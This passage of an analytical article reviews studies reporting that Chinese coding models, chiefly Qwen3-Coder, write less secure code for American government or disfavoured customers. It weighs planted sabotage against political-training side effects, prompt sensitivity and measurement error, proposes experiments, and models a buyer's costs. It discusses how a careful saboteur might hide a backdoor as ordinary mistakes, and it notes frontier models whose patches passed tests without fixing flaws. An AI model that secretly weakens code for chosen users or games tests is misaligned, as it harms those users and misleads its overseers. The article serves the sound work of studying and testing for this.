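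The edited model also wrote safer code for neutral customers, such as a football club. Leaks fell from 37% to 30%, and hackable apps from 59% to 48%. Nobody had a political reason to give these customers leaky software, so the edit seems to have changed the model's coding more generally. This makes it less informative than an edit that removed only the political slant.

The evidence that the edit closed the gaps is also uneven. Going by the rounded rates, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one observed about 2% of the time for the Hong Kong gap and about 16% of the time for each of the other two, so the data don't clearly show that the edit narrowed those two. In another comparison, which anoni.net reports from Hirundo's appendix, the edited model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect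 having moved from the country to the type of organisation, but the type of organisation may have mattered all along.

Hirundo acknowledges in the same appendix that its study can't tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

### Replications, replies and retellings

The studies partly support one another. Using different tasks and measures, Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for American government or military customers. But Booz Allen reused CrowdStrike's prompt format and some of its phrases, and Hirundo reused Booz Allen's football club example, so the studies could share a design weakness.

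anoni.net looked for an independent replication of Hirundo's results and a response from the Qwen team, and had found neither by 1 November 2026. SecurityLab had reported three days earlier that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. The two accounts can both be right if someone reanalysed the published results without running the experiment again. Hirundo has put its edited model online, so other researchers can at least repeat the comparison.

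All three companies could gain from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, Booz Allen sells model evaluations to the government, and Hirundo sells the repair. That is a good reason to want the raw answers and a list of every comparison they made, although it doesn't make their measurements wrong. Each company admits that it can't show intent.

Some of the caution disappeared when people retold the results. CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, but Cyber Daily quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers calling the issue a serious supply chain threat. According to Uren, Republican congressman Darin LaHood cited the study as a sign that the CCP would use "any tool at its disposal" against American security. In a summary marked as AI-generated, OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising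 Security Concerns* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that got worse, although Kimi's score had not changed. Luria describes both earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors, though Booz Allen had reported finding none in the code.

### Four ways to explain the gap

*Planted sabotage* means someone trained the model to write weaker code for chosen customers. It was tampering if an employee or an intruder did this without approval, and a hostile developer-chosen slant if Alibaba or DeepSeek approved it.

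The weaker code could be a *side effect of political training*, which would make it unintended bias. Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in mainland China to follow the state's political line, and developers train their models accordingly. A model that learned to treat Falun Gong as bad might behave badly whenever the name appears, even when writing a login page. CrowdStrike favours this explanation and suggests that the behaviour is a case of emergent misalignment.

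*Ordinary prompt sensitivity* means that almost any change of wording alters the code a little. Claude's score fell by 18% when the customer became the US government, but nobody treats this as evidence that Anthropic sabotages code for other customers. The phrase "defense contractor", for example, might be associated with complicated, badly maintained software, whichever country the contractor is in.

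*Measurement error* means that the model treats customers alike but the test wrongly shows a difference. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060*, a hobbyist's benchmark of the same version of Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo used, shows how easily a test can misjudge a model. The model scored 61%, the lowest of five, but in two-thirds of its failures it wrote correct code and then added an explanation that the testing program couldn't run.

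These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Planted sabotage | Side effect of political training | Prompt sensitivity | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Describe the same customer in 20 ways** | Gap stays, unless it needs an exact phrase | Gap stays | Gap varies and may reverse | Gap varies at random |
| **Name unrelated customers, such as a Brazilian hospital** | Little effect | Little effect | Gaps of similar size | A few false gaps |
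| **Repeat the same prompts with more runs and working attacks** | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears |
| **Ask for other work, such as a budget** | Normal work | Worse work too | Better or worse | No consistent gap |
| **Test a copy from before the political training** | Gap, if someone planted it earlier | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| **Give a clean model the political training only** | No gap | Gap appears | No new gap | No gap |

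More than one of them may be true. The 130% could combine a modest real gap with an unlucky sample, for example.

Of the possible explanations, sabotage fits the published results worst. A saboteur would want the customer to use the code, so it would make little sense for R1 to refuse Falun Gong nearly half the time. The main flaw in Qwen's apps was also a common beginner's mistake. The apps checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. The model also gave the Chinese contractor a hackable app 59% of the time, so a saboteur would have had little need to raise the rate by 11 percentage points for the American contractor.

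But none of this rules out sabotage. A careful saboteur might want a small gap made up of common mistakes, because it would look accidental. The case against sabotage also depends on how rare tampering is, since an unusual gap is weak evidence of tampering when so many models have gaps with innocent causes.

CrowdStrike found that a smaller version of R1, made by training Meta's Llama on the full model's answers, often showed even larger gaps. If someone had secretly edited a few of R1's neurons to respond to a rare trigger, training on ordinary answers would probably not have passed the behaviour on. A broad bias against certain groups could spread that way more easily, but so could sabotage that affected many of the answers.

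### Does a stronger political slant mean weaker code?

If political training causes the weak code, the models with the strongest political slant should have the largest gaps in code quality between users. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, measured the slant in October 2026. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and rated how closely the answers followed official positions.

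The Chinese models differed a good deal on political questions. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and more often endorsed the official position. Some models from other countries also occasionally repeated CCP narratives.

Ozerov did not measure code security, and most of his models are newer than the ones in the coding studies. Booz Allen's figures allow a rough comparison, with refusals standing in for political slant:

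| Model | Refused China-related tasks | Change in vulnerability score for US government users |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniMax M2.5** | 80% | Small rise |
| **Qwen3-Coder** | 54% | +130% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 32% | None |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | 8% | Small rise |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 2% | −18% |

Among the Chinese models, the one that refused most had only a small rise in flaws, and Kimi had no rise although it refused four times as often as DeepSeek. This counts somewhat against a simple link between political training and weak code. However, the comparison covers only four models, and Ozerov found that refusals are not the main way a pro-China slant appears.

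He also found that most models gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Telling a model that it was working for a US company generally reduced its slant, and so did running Chinese models inside the software that turns them into coding agents. The result for US companies doesn't fit well with the idea that American customers bring out a model's pro-China side, although a model could give Americans more agreeable opinions and still write them worse code. The result for coding agents is a reason to doubt that tests with bare prompts, like CrowdStrike's, predict what a company would see in daily use.

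### Experiments that could decide it

The most useful experiment for an outsider would vary the country and the type of organisation independently. It would request code for American, Chinese and Brazilian defence contractors, hospitals and football clubs, using dozens of tasks and many descriptions of each organisation, and would report refusals separately. If American contractors and American hospitals both got worse code than their Chinese counterparts, that would suggest nationality affects code quality. The type of organisation would be the likelier factor if contractors from all three countries got worse code than the football clubs.

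The researchers would also have to publish their list of comparisons before they began, and test enough apps. To detect a gap between 59% and 70% by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 290 apps per customer, compared with Hirundo's 190. If they made 100 comparisons and tightened the significance threshold to account for that, they would need about 700 per customer.

Hirundo's edit also needs a control. Someone could use the same method and amount of training to make Qwen3-Coder forget something harmless, such as cooking. If that also removed the gap between customers, Hirundo's result would have little to do with politics.

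University researchers could also test the political explanation. They could take an open model that shows no gap in code quality between groups, then train one copy on official Chinese answers to political questions and another on equally long answers about geography, with no code in either training set. They would then ask both copies to write apps for a Uyghur group and for a football club. A gap only in the first copy would show that political training can cause the problem, but not that it did so in Qwen.

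Only Alibaba can check directly for sabotage in Qwen3-Coder. It could search its training data for examples that pair American customers with insecure code, then test checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Simon Willison argues on his blog that outsiders without the training data can't conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes.

### What a buyer can decide now

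A company that has to choose a coding model this month can compare the expected costs without knowing anyone's motive:

expected cost = price of the model + testing + (flawed apps that go live × average loss from each)

Suppose an American contractor builds 100 small apps a year. The Chinese model costs it $10,000 and writes a hackable app 70% of the time, as in Hirundo's test. An American model costs $60,000 and writes a hackable app 50% of the time. Testing and repairs cost $2,000 per app and catch 90% of the hackable ones, and each hackable app that goes live costs an average of $20,000. All of these numbers except the 70% are invented.

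| Choice | Model | Testing | Hackable apps that go live | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use the Chinese model untested** | $10,000 | – | 70 | $1,400,000 | $1,410,000 |
| **Use it and test every app** | $10,000 | $200,000 | 7 | $140,000 | $350,000 |
| **Replace it, without testing** | $60,000 | – | 50 | $1,000,000 | $1,060,000 |
| **Replace it and test every app** | $60,000 | $200,000 | 5 | $100,000 | $360,000 |

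Testing saves far more than changing the model. The 11-point gap between the two contractors costs $220,000 a year without testing and $22,000 with it. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026), a later Lawfare article, similarly argues that anyone using Qwen's code needs other checks, because even the favoured customer got an app that failed more than half the time.

American models need the checks too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws in real software. Both models had low success rates, and their patches sometimes passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

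The possibility of sabotage changes the calculation if a planted flaw could get past the tests. With testing, the Chinese model is $10,000 cheaper in the example. If a missed flaw of that kind would cost $5 million, the saving is worth it only if using the Chinese model adds less than this to the chance of one:

$10,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 0.2%

For a shop that could lose $100,000, the limit is 10%. So an air force and a shop can reasonably choose different models even if they read the same studies and agree that sabotage is unlikely.

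### Ban the models or test them?

Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese and other "untrusted" models by default from government work and critical infrastructure. It argues that existing supply-chain rules allow this, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of one of them in the Anthropic case would not require proof of malice. The Department of War and some other agencies already bar Chinese models from their systems. Booz Allen also compares the models with equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which the United States is spending billions of dollars to remove.

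A ban is reasonable for weapons and classified systems because the possible losses are enormous, the training data are unavailable, and no test can rule out every trigger. But those reasons would be just as strong if Qwen had written equally secure code for everyone, and the 130% figure adds little to them.

Country of origin is a poor measure of code quality. In Booz Allen's own test, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, better than Claude's, so a ban on Chinese models would exclude the one that did best. Origin can also be hard to identify. Luria notes that the coding tool Cursor and Thomson Reuters both have models built on Chinese ones, so an agency that bans Qwen could still buy a product built on it unless the seller has to disclose the underlying model.

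For most private companies, targeted testing is the better choice. Booz Allen's advice to them comes close to this, recommending that they restrict untrusted foreign models in sensitive work unless someone has tested the models independently and keeps monitoring them. The tests should use the company's real system prompt, including its name and line of business, and run each request several times, because the same prompt can produce safe code once and unsafe code the next time. They should also attack the finished app instead of only scanning its code. When Hirundo ran Semgrep, a common scanner, with one set of rules on 1,840 of its apps, the scanner flagged two, while working attacks broke into 1,144.
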